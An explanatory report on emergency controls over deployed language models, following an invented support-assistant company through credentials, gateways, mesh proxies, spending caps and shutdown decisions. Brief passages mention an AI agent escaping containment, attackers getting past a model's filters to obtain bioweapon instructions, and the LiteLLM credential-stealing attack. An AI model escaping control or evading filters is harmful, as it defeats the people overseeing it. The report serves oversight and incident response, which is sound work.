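# Emergency controls on a deployed language model: revoking credentials, rerouting traffic and limiting users

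## How a request reaches a deployed model and where it can be stopped

A deployed language model runs on servers and answers requests that other programs send over a network. Those programs may be chat windows, coding tools or customer-service systems, and their makers often rent the model from another company. When someone misuses the model, or the model misbehaves, the people responsible can change the program that calls it, which usually means writing, testing and releasing new code. They can also cut off something the program depends on, such as the secret string that identifies it, one user's sign-in or the network route to the model. This is often faster, but it tends to disrupt innocent users, because many of them may rely on the same string or route.

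Other industries have long used emergency shutdowns. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, November 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares proposals for AI with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants under hazardous conditions. US policymakers have recently proposed making kill switches compulsory for AI, and some proposals would let officials order their use.

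A model's provider is the organisation that serves it, and a deployer is an organisation that builds a product on it. One organisation can be both. The provider accepts requests and returns output at a network address called the model endpoint. Sometimes a cloud host operates between the provider and the deployer and checks a separate set of credentials.

In this invented example, a company sells a support assistant to 200 client organisations, called tenants because they share one system. The company sends 1,000 requests a second to a provider's hosted model and keeps a fallback model on its own server cluster, so it is a deployer of the first model and both provider and deployer of the second. One account at one client is sending 5 harmful requests a second, or 0.5% of the traffic. The company wants to block those requests without interrupting the other 995.

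### From sign-in to the model

An employee of a client organisation signs in to the assistant through an identity provider, a service that confirms users' identities to other systems. Either the company or the client may run this service. If the client runs it, the client's administrators are the ones who can disable the employee's account there. After sign-in, the employee's browser receives an access token, a short-lived credential that other systems accept until it expires, though any of them can refuse it sooner. Refusing a sign-in affects only one person and does not by itself invalidate a token that person already holds.

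The browser sends the employee's question and the token to the product's own code. The code checks the token, adds instructions and whatever background the model needs, and forwards the result. It could instead refuse the request at this point. If the product already has a working button for banning single accounts, the company may need nothing else. Otherwise, it has to write the code that refuses requests first.

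The code needs its own credential to send the request further. This is often an API key, a long-lived secret string that identifies a program to a service. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, programs can use either API keys or short-lived access tokens. Both are sent in the same request header as "bearer" credentials, which work for whoever holds them. OpenAI tells developers to keep API keys on the server and out of browsers and apps, so in the example no user at any of the 200 clients holds the provider's key. If the company uses a single key, revoking it stops all 1,000 requests a second.

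Many deployers send all their model requests through a gateway, a server that can check, change or refuse them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers and reaches over 100 models. The gateway reads the caller's credential, then waits for the body of the request, which contains the model's name. It authenticates the caller, looks up the model, checks whether this caller may use it, obtains the provider's credential, and applies rate and spending limits. A rate limit caps requests, spending or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a given time. If the gateway refuses a request at any step, the provider never receives it. Callers hold only an internal credential, so PayPal can refuse one developer or application without revoking anything at the provider.

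When a gateway cannot complete a check, it can either refuse the request (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). PayPal's gateway fails closed on access rules but open on metrics, so an outage in the metrics service does not interrupt traffic.

Traffic between the company's own services may also pass through a service mesh, a layer of proxies that follow central rules. In Istio, a widely used mesh, a proxy can run beside each service and handle all traffic in and out, as Istio's *Architecture* describes. A request from the product to the gateway would then pass through two proxies, one beside each service, and either could refuse it. Operators can add these proxies to an existing system without rewriting its code. The proxies form the data plane, which applies the rules to requests, and a control plane stores the rules and distributes them to the proxies.

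The propagation delay is the time between issuing a change and enforcing it everywhere. Providers' systems also have this delay. According to OpenAI, revoking an API key takes effect in a few seconds, while most other changes that affect a key's authentication take up to 15 minutes, and some take longer.

At the model endpoint the provider makes its own check. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists the numbered codes that a refused caller receives:

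- 401 for a key that is malformed, revoked or expired
- 403 for a key without permission for the resource
- 404 for a resource that the server cannot find
- 429 for an organisation that has hit a rate limit or certain spending caps.

For customers who reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, a 401 can also indicate a problem with their Amazon credentials, so the cloud host can refuse requests too. Error codes can be ambiguous. PayPal's gateway, for instance, returns 404 both for a model that does not exist and for one the caller may not use, to avoid revealing restricted models.

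A cloud host may not let deployers control access to each model separately. In Azure OpenAI, keys and access roles applied to a whole instance of the service, including every model deployed on it, according to Microsoft's guidance as of April 2025. Microsoft suggested a gateway for deployers who needed finer control.

The provider also has difficulty stopping individual people, because it knows the deployer's credential but not the deployer's users. In its guidance on safety checks, OpenAI recommends that deployers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a stable code for the end user, such as a hashed email address. OpenAI can then block that one identifier, though it currently cannot unblock it. Deployers do not have to send identifiers. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the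 requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the whole organisation's access to that model. In the example, 200 clients could lose the assistant because of one account.

### The answer on its way back

The provider can still intervene while the model streams its answer a little at a time. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the model may decline in ordinary prose, and that classifiers check the content for policy violations during streaming and can end an answer partway. An answer ended by a classifier carries the stop reason "refusal" but still arrives with the success code 200, so an operator who watches only error rates will miss it. OpenAI sometimes delays the stream for a user who may be violating its policies so that it can run additional checks before any text appears. If the checks fail, the user receives nothing.

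Blocks elsewhere on the path often come too late for in-flight work, meaning requests, streams and queued jobs that a system accepted before the block took effect. In PayPal's gateway, the service that decides access acts before a request leaves and, by default, acts again only when the stream ends, to record usage and cost. A rule changed mid-answer would therefore not stop that answer by this route. The delay may be short for a typed question, but the gateway also carries voice calls of up to 30 minutes. Even when a provider blocks a request itself, it may be unclear whether the response stopped. OpenAI's safety alerts have a field that shows whether OpenAI registered a block on a request, but the documentation says this "does not confirm that response execution stopped".

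### Two senses of "application"

Network engineers divide a network's work into numbered layers. Layer 3 moves packets between addresses, layer 4 manages connections, and layer 7, the "application layer", handles the contents of a request (its path, headers and body). Gateways work at layer 7. PayPal's gateway has to, because it must read the body to find the model's name.

For an operator in an emergency, "below the application" means outside the product's own code, in credentials, identity systems, gateways or the network. A gateway rule that inspects the full text of a prompt is still below the application in this sense, because the company can change the rule without releasing a new version of the support assistant. Mesh rules are too. Istio's *Security Best Practices* notes that the proxy enforces authorisation policies, whereas the backend application would usually control access otherwise.

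The network layer still affects how precisely a rule can block traffic. Istio's ztunnel proxy works only at layers 3 and 4 and does not read HTTP headers. According to Istio's *Sidecar or ambient?*, end-user authorisation is not available at layer 4, while layer 7 rules can require a particular user's credentials. A layer 4 rule could therefore cut the support assistant off from the gateway, but could not block only the one abusive account.

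### Who can stop what

Feldgoise and colleagues describe intervention levels that extend well beyond the request path, from the hardware and physical infrastructure that an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. They need not be the developer or owner of the technology. At each level an owner can act narrowly or broadly, which might mean blocking one network address or many, or disconnecting a single chip or an entire data centre. Broader actions may cause more collateral damage, but Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a serious incident can justify one, and that an AI agent that has escaped its contained environment may require several broad switches and more coordination between owners.

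The table applies the same distinctions to the invented company. Its entries are illustrations.

| Point of refusal | Who holds the control | Narrowest effect | Broadest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | The company, or a client that runs its own | One account | Everyone who signs in through it |
| Product's code | The company | One account, if the code has such a switch | All 200 clients |
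| Gateway | The company | One account, if requests carry the user's identity | All 200 clients, on every model behind the gateway |
| Mesh proxy | The company | One account at layer 7; one service at layer 4 | All traffic between the company's services |
| Cloud host's access check, if there is a host | The host; the company manages its own keys and roles | One credential | Every model the company uses through that host |
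| Provider's authentication check | The provider; the company can revoke its own keys | One key | Every deployer that uses the model |
| Provider's safety checks | The provider | One answer, or one user with a safety identifier | The company's whole organisation |

The more precisely an owner can tell requests apart, the more narrowly it can act. Feldgoise and colleagues mention IP address filtering as one way to block a malicious user of a commercial model. This could work at the company's servers, where users connect from their own addresses. The provider receives all the requests from the company's servers, so a filter there would block all of the company's users.

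*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), summarising an article by Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare, reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in practice shut down both models worldwide. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes the interruption as brief, but a deployer with a product built on either model could not have restored the service from its own gateway.

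Such a deployer can send its requests somewhere else. Many systems do this through failover, which automatically reroutes requests to another model, region or provider when one stops answering. Failover weakens a block. If the provider refuses the invented company's traffic and the company's systems treat the refusal as an outage, all 1,000 requests a second may move to the fallback model, including the 5 harmful ones. The company runs that model's endpoint, so it can control the model but the provider cannot.

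### Copies of the weights

All of these controls govern access to a hosted model. They do not affect copies of its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it. Some developers publish their weights for download. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer hosting a model can monitor its use, limit request rates, revoke access and discontinue the model, but loses these powers over downloaded copies. Anyone who downloads a copy can also alter or remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on.

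When platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face remove the files, they create a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But motivated people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere, and nobody can recall them all. Misuse is also harder to detect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer has no central point from which to observe use after download. It suggests looking for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, but acknowledges that these do not fully replace direct observation.

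Whoever serves a copy of a model has the controls described above over that copy, as the invented company does over its fallback. The person behind the abusive account could download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine. The company could still disable the account, but that would not stop the person from using the downloaded copy.

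## Preparing a gateway that can refuse requests

A gateway can refuse only the requests that pass through it. If one team at the invented company has copied the provider's API key into its own program, that program can bypass the gateway and call the model directly. The company therefore has to make the gateway the only path to its models before an emergency. It can remove the provider's keys from every application and store them only in the gateway, and it can configure its network so that only the gateway can connect to the provider. Requests to the company's own fallback model should go through the gateway too, so that one block covers both models.

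Each request to the gateway should also identify the user who sent it. If 1,000 requests a second arrive labelled only "the support assistant", the gateway can refuse all of them or none. The rules about who may use which model should be stored as data that the gateway rereads while it runs, so that operators can close a model without releasing new software.

PayPal's gateway meets most of these conditions. Sasidharan and colleagues list the problems that arise when each application connects to providers separately: long-lived keys spread through the applications, nobody can revoke them from one place, and nobody can reliably trace a call to the person who authorised it. PayPal already had hundreds of applications in production and could not ask every team to rewrite its connection, so its engineers put Envoy, an open-source proxy, in front of the existing service. They then moved authentication,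 credentials and access rules into the new system one at a time, behind the same entry point.

### Identifying the caller

Callers of PayPal's gateway present one of three kinds of internal credential. A developer has a personal token tied to a corporate identity. A business application has a credential that identifies the application but not an individual person. A platform acting for signed-in users presents a signed token from what PayPal calls its mint service.

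To get such a token, the platform sends proof to the mint that a user has signed in through PayPal's single sign-on. The mint checks that the proof came through a registered platform, then issues a token that names both the user and the platform. The platform cannot choose which user the token names, and the token cannot outlast the sign-in proof. The gateway verifies the token's signature without calling the mint on each request. This saves time, but if the mint were closed, existing tokens would keep working until they expired, unless a gateway rule refused the user.

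The hypothetical company would need something like the mint, because with an ordinary application credential its gateway could not distinguish the abusive account from other accounts at the 200 clients. If each request carried a signed token naming the account and the client, one rule could refuse only that account's requests.

The gateway also has to log each caller's identity. PayPal's gateway first reported usage through an in-memory queue, which silently lost records when it filled up or when a caller disconnected early. Engineers moved the record to the proxy's access log, which also covers refused and interrupted requests, so operators can see who is still sending requests after a block.

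### Supplying the provider's credential

The gateway obtains the provider's credential on the caller's behalf and never passes it to the caller, an arrangement known as credential brokering. A leaked application configuration therefore does not expose a provider's key.

The form of the credential depends on the provider. For models hosted in a cloud, the gateway can use its own identity in that cloud. For application traffic, it can use a short-lived credential limited to the calling application. The gateway's configuration contains the names of secrets but not their values, which the gateway fetches from a managed secret store at runtime.

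The gateway also caches some credentials, and discards a cached one if the provider answers with a 401 or 403. If an operator replaces a key without revoking the old one, the gateway may therefore keep using the old key for a while. Revocation also takes time to take effect, and the delay depends on the provider.

### Access rules as data

Early versions of PayPal's gateway hard-coded the choice of provider and the paths to each model, so every new model required a deployment. PayPal replaced that code with a registry, a validated list of models, providers, prices and routes that administrators can edit. The gateway translates a model's aliases into one permanent identifier, so a caller cannot avoid a rule by using another name for the same model. Rules can also use tags to select a group of models, such as all those from one vendor.

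Sasidharan and colleagues describe several layers of access rules. A model must first be in the registry. Platform administrators, who act for the whole organisation, can then grant or deny access to whole business units or to everyone who reports to a particular leader. A business unit's own administrators can switch a model off for their unit without waiting for approval, but they cannot switch on a model locked at the platform level. Other layers limit a new model to named people or to groups in a pilot programme.

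Each layer normally narrows what the layers above it allow, but pilots can be an exception. When a pilot's rules are fully in force, they override the platform's and the business unit's access decisions for the people enrolled in the pilot. An operator who closes a model to everyone during an incident should therefore check whether a pilot still allows access to it.

PayPal designed these rules mainly to control cost and approve models, and none of the layers simply bans one person. The nearest equivalent may be a pilot group with one member and a list of forbidden models. A company preparing for misuse would do better to add a list of banned accounts and check it first.

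### Spending blocks and pauses

PayPal's gateway can also refuse people who have spent too much. It records each person's spending separately for every model and for each day, week and month. A spending rule names a group of people, a set of models, a period and a threshold. To apply it, the gateway computes

ρ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / θ

where each c is what the person has spent on one of the n models in the current period, and θ is the threshold. If ρ reaches 1 and the rule carries a block, the gateway refuses further requests for those models.

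The gateway recalculates spending for every request, so a new rule counts money spent before the rule existed. Suppose an abusive user has spent $45 on one model and $15 on another since midnight. A new daily cap of $20 across both models gives ρ = 3 and blocks the next request, while a $20 cap on the second model alone gives ρ = 0.75 and blocks nothing. The set of models a rule covers matters in an emergency because a user blocked from one family of models can continue with another.

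A cap like this blocks a user only until the period ends, so someone blocked by a daily cap at 11:50 p.m. can spend another $20 at midnight. A rule can instead pause a user for a fixed number of hours, but the pause takes effect at most once per rule in each period, so a user who returns after it on the same day does not trigger it again.

The gateway records the cost of a request when the answer ends. If each harmful answer took 20 seconds, a user sending 5 requests a second would have about 100 uncounted answers in progress, and the cap would take effect roughly that many answers late.

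Two settings can make a new cap ineffective. One is shadow mode, in which the gateway calculates what a rule would do but doesn't refuse any requests. PayPal introduces new controls this way to avoid blocking people by mistake. The other is an approved exception that gives a business unit a higher cap, which replaces the platform's cap for the unit's members if both cover the same models and period. A platform administrator can prevent this by locking the maximum.

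These spending rules apply to people, including those who act through a platform with a minted token, but not to requests that carry only an application credential. If the support assistant's requests carried only that credential, the invented company could not use these rules to cap the abusive account.

### Getting a new rule into force

A saved rule takes effect only once the gateway's servers load it. PayPal's control plane stores the change in a database, and a separate process assembles the current rules and registry into a versioned package called a policy bundle. The servers regularly check for a newer bundle and load it without restarting. Sasidharan and colleagues say that registry changes take effect within one publication cycle but don't say how long a cycle lasts, so a company copying the design should measure its own.

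If a new bundle fails to load, the server keeps the last one that worked. This is sensible for routine changes, since a typing error in a price should not stop every request. During an incident, however, the last working bundle still admits the abusive user. An administrator may see the block correctly saved in the database while the gateway enforces the earlier rules.

PayPal's management interface shows the saved revision and the enforced revision separately. After saving an emergency rule, an operator should wait for the two to match before announcing that the block is on. If they still differ after the usual delay, the operator can look for the loading error and publish a corrected rule, or use a different control in the meantime. The operator should also check the activation time, because PayPal's administrators can schedule changes for midnight in a chosen time zone.

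The table gives PayPal's documented response to each kind of failure. The last column is an inference about what each would mean during an incident.

| What fails | What the gateway does | Meaning during an incident |
|---|---|---|
| The service that decides access | Rejects the request | Blocks hold, but innocent callers lose access too |
| The evaluation of an access rule | Denies access | Blocks hold; some permitted requests may fail |
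| The evaluation of a spending rule | Denies the request if the rule is in force; only logs the error in shadow mode | The operator has to know which mode is on |
| A data-protection check | Does not send the request | No unchecked prompt reaches the provider |
| The rules or registry at startup | Does not start | Replacement servers may be unavailable |
| The loading of a new policy bundle | Keeps the last working version | A new block may not be in force |
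| The metrics service | Lets traffic continue | Dashboards may go blank while blocks still work |
| The caller's connection, partway through an answer | Still writes a usage record | Investigators can still see the request |

A faulty bundle could cause two of these failures at once. Servers already running would keep the old rules, and any server that started afterwards would not serve requests. The abusive user could then still get through while the gateway lost capacity.

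PayPal's gateway also limits failover. It retries a request once at another endpoint, and only after a connection failure or a service-unavailable response. It returns other errors to the caller, so it does not reroute a request that a provider refuses with a 401, 403 or 429.

### Voice calls already in progress

PayPal's gateway carries more than 2,000 voice calls at a time, and each call keeps one connection open throughout. To avoid cutting customers off, a server stops accepting new connections before it shuts down and can wait up to an hour for its existing calls to finish. Sasidharan and colleagues report more than ten deployments during live voice traffic without a dropped call.

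The same feature makes a restart a poor way to stop misuse, because the server lets the harmful call finish along with the others. Suppose 2,000 calls are open, each lasting 30 minutes, and that they started at evenly spaced times. If the operator blocks all new calls, 1,000 of the old ones will still be running 15 minutes later. Killing a server would end its calls at once, including those of innocent customers. A company with long calls should therefore have a tested command that finds and closes a single connection.

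### Scale and added delay

A gateway that slowed every request would tempt teams to bypass it. As of September 2026, PayPal's gateway handled millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day, with 99.999% availability by PayPal's own measure. Its busiest workload peaked at 60,000 requests a minute, or 1,000 a second, the same rate as the invented company's.

In a benchmark, two gateway instances, each with four virtual processors, handled about 2,200 requests a second. The gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 11 milliseconds, and no request failed. Doubling the load from about 1,100 requests a second did not change either delay.

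The test was easier than real traffic. It used a stand-in model that always took 110 milliseconds, and it measured the delay only until the response began, so it left out the time spent translating the answer as it streamed. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could verify callers from its cache. The benchmark covered only the core request path, and the delay in production varies with the rules and features that each workload uses. Sasidharan and colleagues did not test higher loads and make no claim about behaviour near the gateway's limit. Even so, a few milliseconds add little to the wait for a support assistant whose answers may take several seconds.

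### The gateway as a target

The main objection to a mandatory gateway is that it puts access to every provider in one place. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway is a high-value target and that its security must match that of the most sensitive workload it serves. Attackers have already targeted LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, through its software packages and by breaking into a running copy.

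On March 24, 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the compromise. The added code was designed to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables (program settings that often include API keys) and send them to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach tied to the attack and said it was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

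LiteLLM's maintainers put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. A company checking whether it installed a malicious version should use a longer period than either. LiteLLM tells users to check installations made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time the packages had been deleted.

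In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner to a specific version, so a compromised release could enter the build. All the build steps shared one environment, which gave the scanner access to the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM releases. The maintainers have since begun to separate the steps and replace those credentials with short-lived ones.

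The two malicious versions did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway and its dependencies, because the image used fixed versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest. It recommends lock files, which record the exact version and checksum of each package, and a waiting period before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images so that users can verify where they came from.

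Keeping a gateway on a fixed version can leave it exposed to other flaws. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, describe a bug in the code that checks callers' API keys. Under certain conditions, someone without a valid key could use a specially written request to reach the gateway's database. The bug affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6 (the last version before the malicious ones) and 1.83.0 (the clean release that followed). A company that stayed on either would have avoided the stolen-credentials attack but kept the bug. PyPI advises pairing the waiting period with vulnerability scanning so that the wait doesn't delay security fixes.

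Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a running LiteLLM gateway. The attackers probably entered through an exposed part of the gateway. They searched its environment variables for provider keys, the gateway's master key and the database address and password. They then copied database tables that could contain provider keys and the virtual keys that the gateway issues to its callers. An intruder with the master key may also be able to lift an emergency block. Some gateways are easier to enter. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that, in research by the security company Wiz, nearly one in ten public LiteLLM instances still accepted the default key.

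Microsoft recommends protecting an AI gateway as a "Tier-0" secrets store, the level of protection reserved for systems that control access to everything else. Its advice includes these steps:

- Keep the gateway patched, require authentication on every interface, and keep management pages off the public internet.
- Give each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, and do not share the master key.
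- Keep provider keys in a managed secret store and out of environment variables.
- Run the gateway under its own account, with access only to the database objects it needs.
- Block all outbound connections except those to the required providers and services.

The restriction on outbound connections would probably have stopped the malicious LiteLLM packages from sending stolen credentials to the lookalike domain. It has to apply to destinations, whichever program opens the connection, because attackers may have more than one way to send data out. In the break-in that Microsoft investigated, the attackers' code could try three tools in case one failed.

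A secret store gives less protection once an attacker can run code inside the gateway, because that code may be able to request secrets just as the gateway does. In a separate intrusion that Microsoft describes, attackers altered RAGFlow, a document-retrieval platform, so that it copied each provider key as someone entered it, and the change could survive a restart. A company that suspects its gateway has been compromised should therefore revoke the exposed keys with the provider, using an administrator account that does not depend on the gateway, and rebuild the gateway before giving it new keys.

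Keeping the keys in each application would avoid this single point of theft, but the company would have more copies to protect and no central place to revoke them. It also could not refuse one account without cutting off the rest. For a company with 200 clients on one product, that is a strong reason to accept the concentrated risk, provided it can afford to secure the gateway to this standard.

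## Deciding what to cut, how fast and on whose authority

Once its gateway can identify users, the invented company can stop the abusive account in several ways. They differ in how much legitimate traffic they also stop and how easily the company can undo them. The table compares five controls using illustrative figures for the company. Real delays depend on the systems involved.

| Control | What it stops | Speed | How to reverse it | Bystanders affected |
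|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the provider's API key | Everything sent with that key | Seconds at OpenAI; other providers may differ | Issue and install a new key | All 995 innocent requests a second, if the company has one key |
| Block the person | One account | At once for new sign-ins; existing tokens may work until they expire | Re-enable the account | None, unless people share the account |
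| Limit the account's rate | Requests above the cap | When the gateway loads the rule | Raise or remove the cap | None, if the cap covers only that account |
| Isolate the tenant | One client's traffic | When the mesh proxies load the rule | Remove the rule | The client's other users, about 5 requests a second on average |
| Switch off the endpoint | Every request to that model | New requests stop first; answers in progress may finish | Reopen the endpoint, perhaps after restarting the model | All 995 innocent requests a second, and other deployers if the provider does it |

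The best choice is usually the narrowest control that covers the whole problem. If one person is responsible, blocking the account is enough. If intruders control a client's sign-in system, they can create accounts faster than the company can block them, so isolating that client's tenant makes more sense. If someone has stolen the provider's key, the company has to revoke it, because the thief may not need an account. If the model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, the company has to restrict the model or switch it off, because blocking individual users won't help.

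### Graduated restrictions

An early and detailed account of this approach came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They wrote for developers of the most capable models and argued that testing before release would miss some dangers. Users also find ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. Developers therefore need ways to restrict a model after release, which O'Brien and colleagues sort into five categories:

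- restrictions on users, by blocking some or by admitting only an approved list
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or limiting how far the model can act on its own
- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting its power or destroying it.

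Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's imagined scenarios, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, and users build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers doing safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding more tracking.

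Limiting access to an approved list of customers works only if their accounts are secure. In a second scenario, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the developer can fix them, and the model gives out instructions for making airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected but decides that the attackers could break into their accounts. It withdraws the model completely and restores it only after testing a fix.

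O'Brien and colleagues accept that an emergency shutdown may be necessary but warn that it can break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths or serious economic damage. They recommend arranging fallback systems in advance and stating in contracts that the developer may restrict access. Early shutdowns were easier because few customers depended on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days.

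Revoking an API key does not fit neatly into the five categories because the paper is written from the developer's point of view. For the provider of the hosted model, revoking the invented company's only key restricts one customer, but for the company's 200 clients it is a shutdown.

Companies have since filled some of the gaps. O'Brien and colleagues noted that developers might struggle to identify the users of other companies' products. OpenAI's safety identifiers and the signed tokens in PayPal's gateway both address that problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company also paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. It restored limited access after writing new tests and starting to monitor whole sequences of the model's actions.

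*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) draws on the work of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps cloud customers during security incidents. These customers often improvise, and their response can cause more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent partway through a task can corrupt data that other systems rely on, and returning to an older model can break services built for the newer one.

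Saul recommends writing a decision tree for each part of an AI system before an incident. The tree should list the available actions, what each would cost the business and who has authority to accept that cost. To write it, the company needs an inventory of its API keys, service accounts and other credentials used by programs, with a named person responsible for each. Otherwise, an engineer may revoke a key without knowing which product depends on it. Saul suggests starting with a single AI system and including the consequences of doing nothing. For the support assistant, those depend mainly on how many harmful requests get through before the block.

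### Counting the requests that get through

Start the clock when the first harmful answer reaches the abusive user. Further answers arrive at a steady rate, r, until the block is in force everywhere. That period consists of the time to detect the abuse, the time to decide what to do and the propagation delay. Some in-flight work, W, may still finish after the block. The total number of harmful requests served is therefore

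N = r × (t_detection + t_decision + t_propagation) + W

Starting the clock at the first request instead would count the unfinished answers twice.

Suppose the company takes 20 minutes to notice the abuse and 10 minutes to choose a response. The block takes 5 seconds to spread, and about 100 answers of 20 seconds each are still in progress.

| Part of the sum | Calculation | Harmful requests | Share of total |
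|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 × 1,200 seconds | 6,000 | 66% |
| Decision | 5 × 600 seconds | 3,000 | 33% |
| Propagation | 5 × 5 seconds | 25 | 0.3% |
| In-flight work | 5 × 20 seconds | 100 | 1% |
| Total | | 9,125 | |

Most of the requests get through during detection, and most of the rest during the decision. A block that spread instantly would prevent only 25 requests, while halving the detection time would prevent 3,000. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system that halts the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At the invented account's rate, 175 requests would get through in 35 seconds, compared with 3,000 during the ten-minute decision.

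Propagation delay matters more when the other steps are fast. Suppose an automatic monitor detects the abuse in one minute and triggers a block without waiting for a person. With a 5-second propagation delay, the total falls to 425 requests. With a 15-minute delay, which some changes to OpenAI keys can take, the total is 4,900, and more than nine-tenths of those requests arrive during the delay. A company that automates its response should therefore measure its propagation delays. A later section gives measurements for keys.

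In-flight work can also make up most of the sum. If the abusive user had queued 20,000 prompts to run overnight, those prompts would outnumber all the other requests counted, and the operator would have to cancel the queue as well as block the account.

A temporary rate limit reduces r while people are deciding. If the gateway held the account to one request every ten seconds, 60 requests would get through during a ten-minute decision instead of 3,000. This helps most when each request adds to the harm, as with spam. If the first answer contains working malware, slowing the later ones may achieve little.

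### Acting on uncertain evidence

Operators usually have to act before they are sure that an account is abusive. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, C the cost of a false alarm and H the harm that a block would avert. If the operators block the account, their expected cost is (1 − p)C, because they lose C only when the alarm is false. If they do nothing, their expected cost is pH. Blocking costs less when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

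p > C / (C + H)

Suppose H is 50 in some common unit, such as thousands of dollars. If wrongly blocking one account costs 1, the company should block it when p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If wrongly cutting the endpoint costs 1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,050, or about 95%.

At the 2% threshold, the company would block about 50 innocent accounts for each abusive one. That may be acceptable if a block lasts ten minutes and support staff can lift it. If people lose a week's work, C is larger than 1 and the threshold should rise. For a narrow block, the estimate of H can be rough. If H could be anywhere from 25 to 100, the threshold for the single account only varies between about 4% and 1%.

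The 95% figure for the endpoint depends on a doubtful assumption, which is that the company loses C only when the alarm is false. Cutting the endpoint interrupts 995 innocent requests a second whether or not the abuse is real. Let B be the cost to bystanders, which the company incurs either way, and F the additional cost of a false alarm. The company should then act when

p > (B + F) / (H + F)

For the single account, B is 0 and F is 1, so the threshold is still about 2%. For the endpoint, if all 1,000 units of cost fall on bystanders, the threshold is 1,000/50, or 20. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the company should not cut the endpoint to avert this harm even if it is certain the harm is real. If H were 100,000, however, both formulas would justify cutting the endpoint at a probability of about 1%.

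H should also include only the harm that this control would avert. If blocking the account has already averted 45 of the 50 units, cutting the endpoint can avert only the remaining 5. A block averts less if the user can evade it by opening another account. The formula for a single decision leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Five more minutes of checking would let through 1,500 requests at the full rate but only 30 under the temporary limit, so it often makes sense to slow the account first and investigate afterwards.

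### Who may act inside the company

Saul advises companies to assign authority by the effect on the business as well as by technical severity. At the invented company, the engineer on call could be allowed to slow or block one account without asking anyone. Isolating a client might need both the engineer and the manager responsible for that client. Revoking the only provider key or switching off the endpoint could need two people, because either action would stop the assistant for all 200 clients.

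Requiring a second person to approve an action protects against mistakes and against an intruder who has taken over one administrator's account. But each minute of waiting lets through 300 harmful requests. The company could name several approvers in different time zones and let the engineer act alone if none replies within five minutes. The engineer can block the account in the meantime. A second approval is also sensible for narrow but destructive actions, such as deleting a queue of jobs that may include innocent users' work.

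According to O'Brien and colleagues, automatic triggers suit failures that develop faster than people can respond. They also ensure that a company carries out a restriction it promised in advance. People still need manual controls for cases that the monitoring misses or that require judgement. In the scenario about airborne rabies, software removes users flagged for attacking the filters, while people decide whether to withdraw the model. The invented company could divide the work similarly, with software applying a temporary rate limit and an engineer deciding on a longer block. Automatically shutting down an endpoint would be riskier, because an attacker might trigger the shutdown to take the service down.

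Deadlines can keep a decision from dragging on. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's process, as of September 2026, for handling alerts about misaligned models. The alerts page researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to prove first that the danger is real. OpenAI eventually aims to fully automate shutdown for severe problems. For the invented account, a 30-minute wait at the full rate would let through 9,000 requests, so the company would want a much shorter deadline or a rate limit that starts with the alert.

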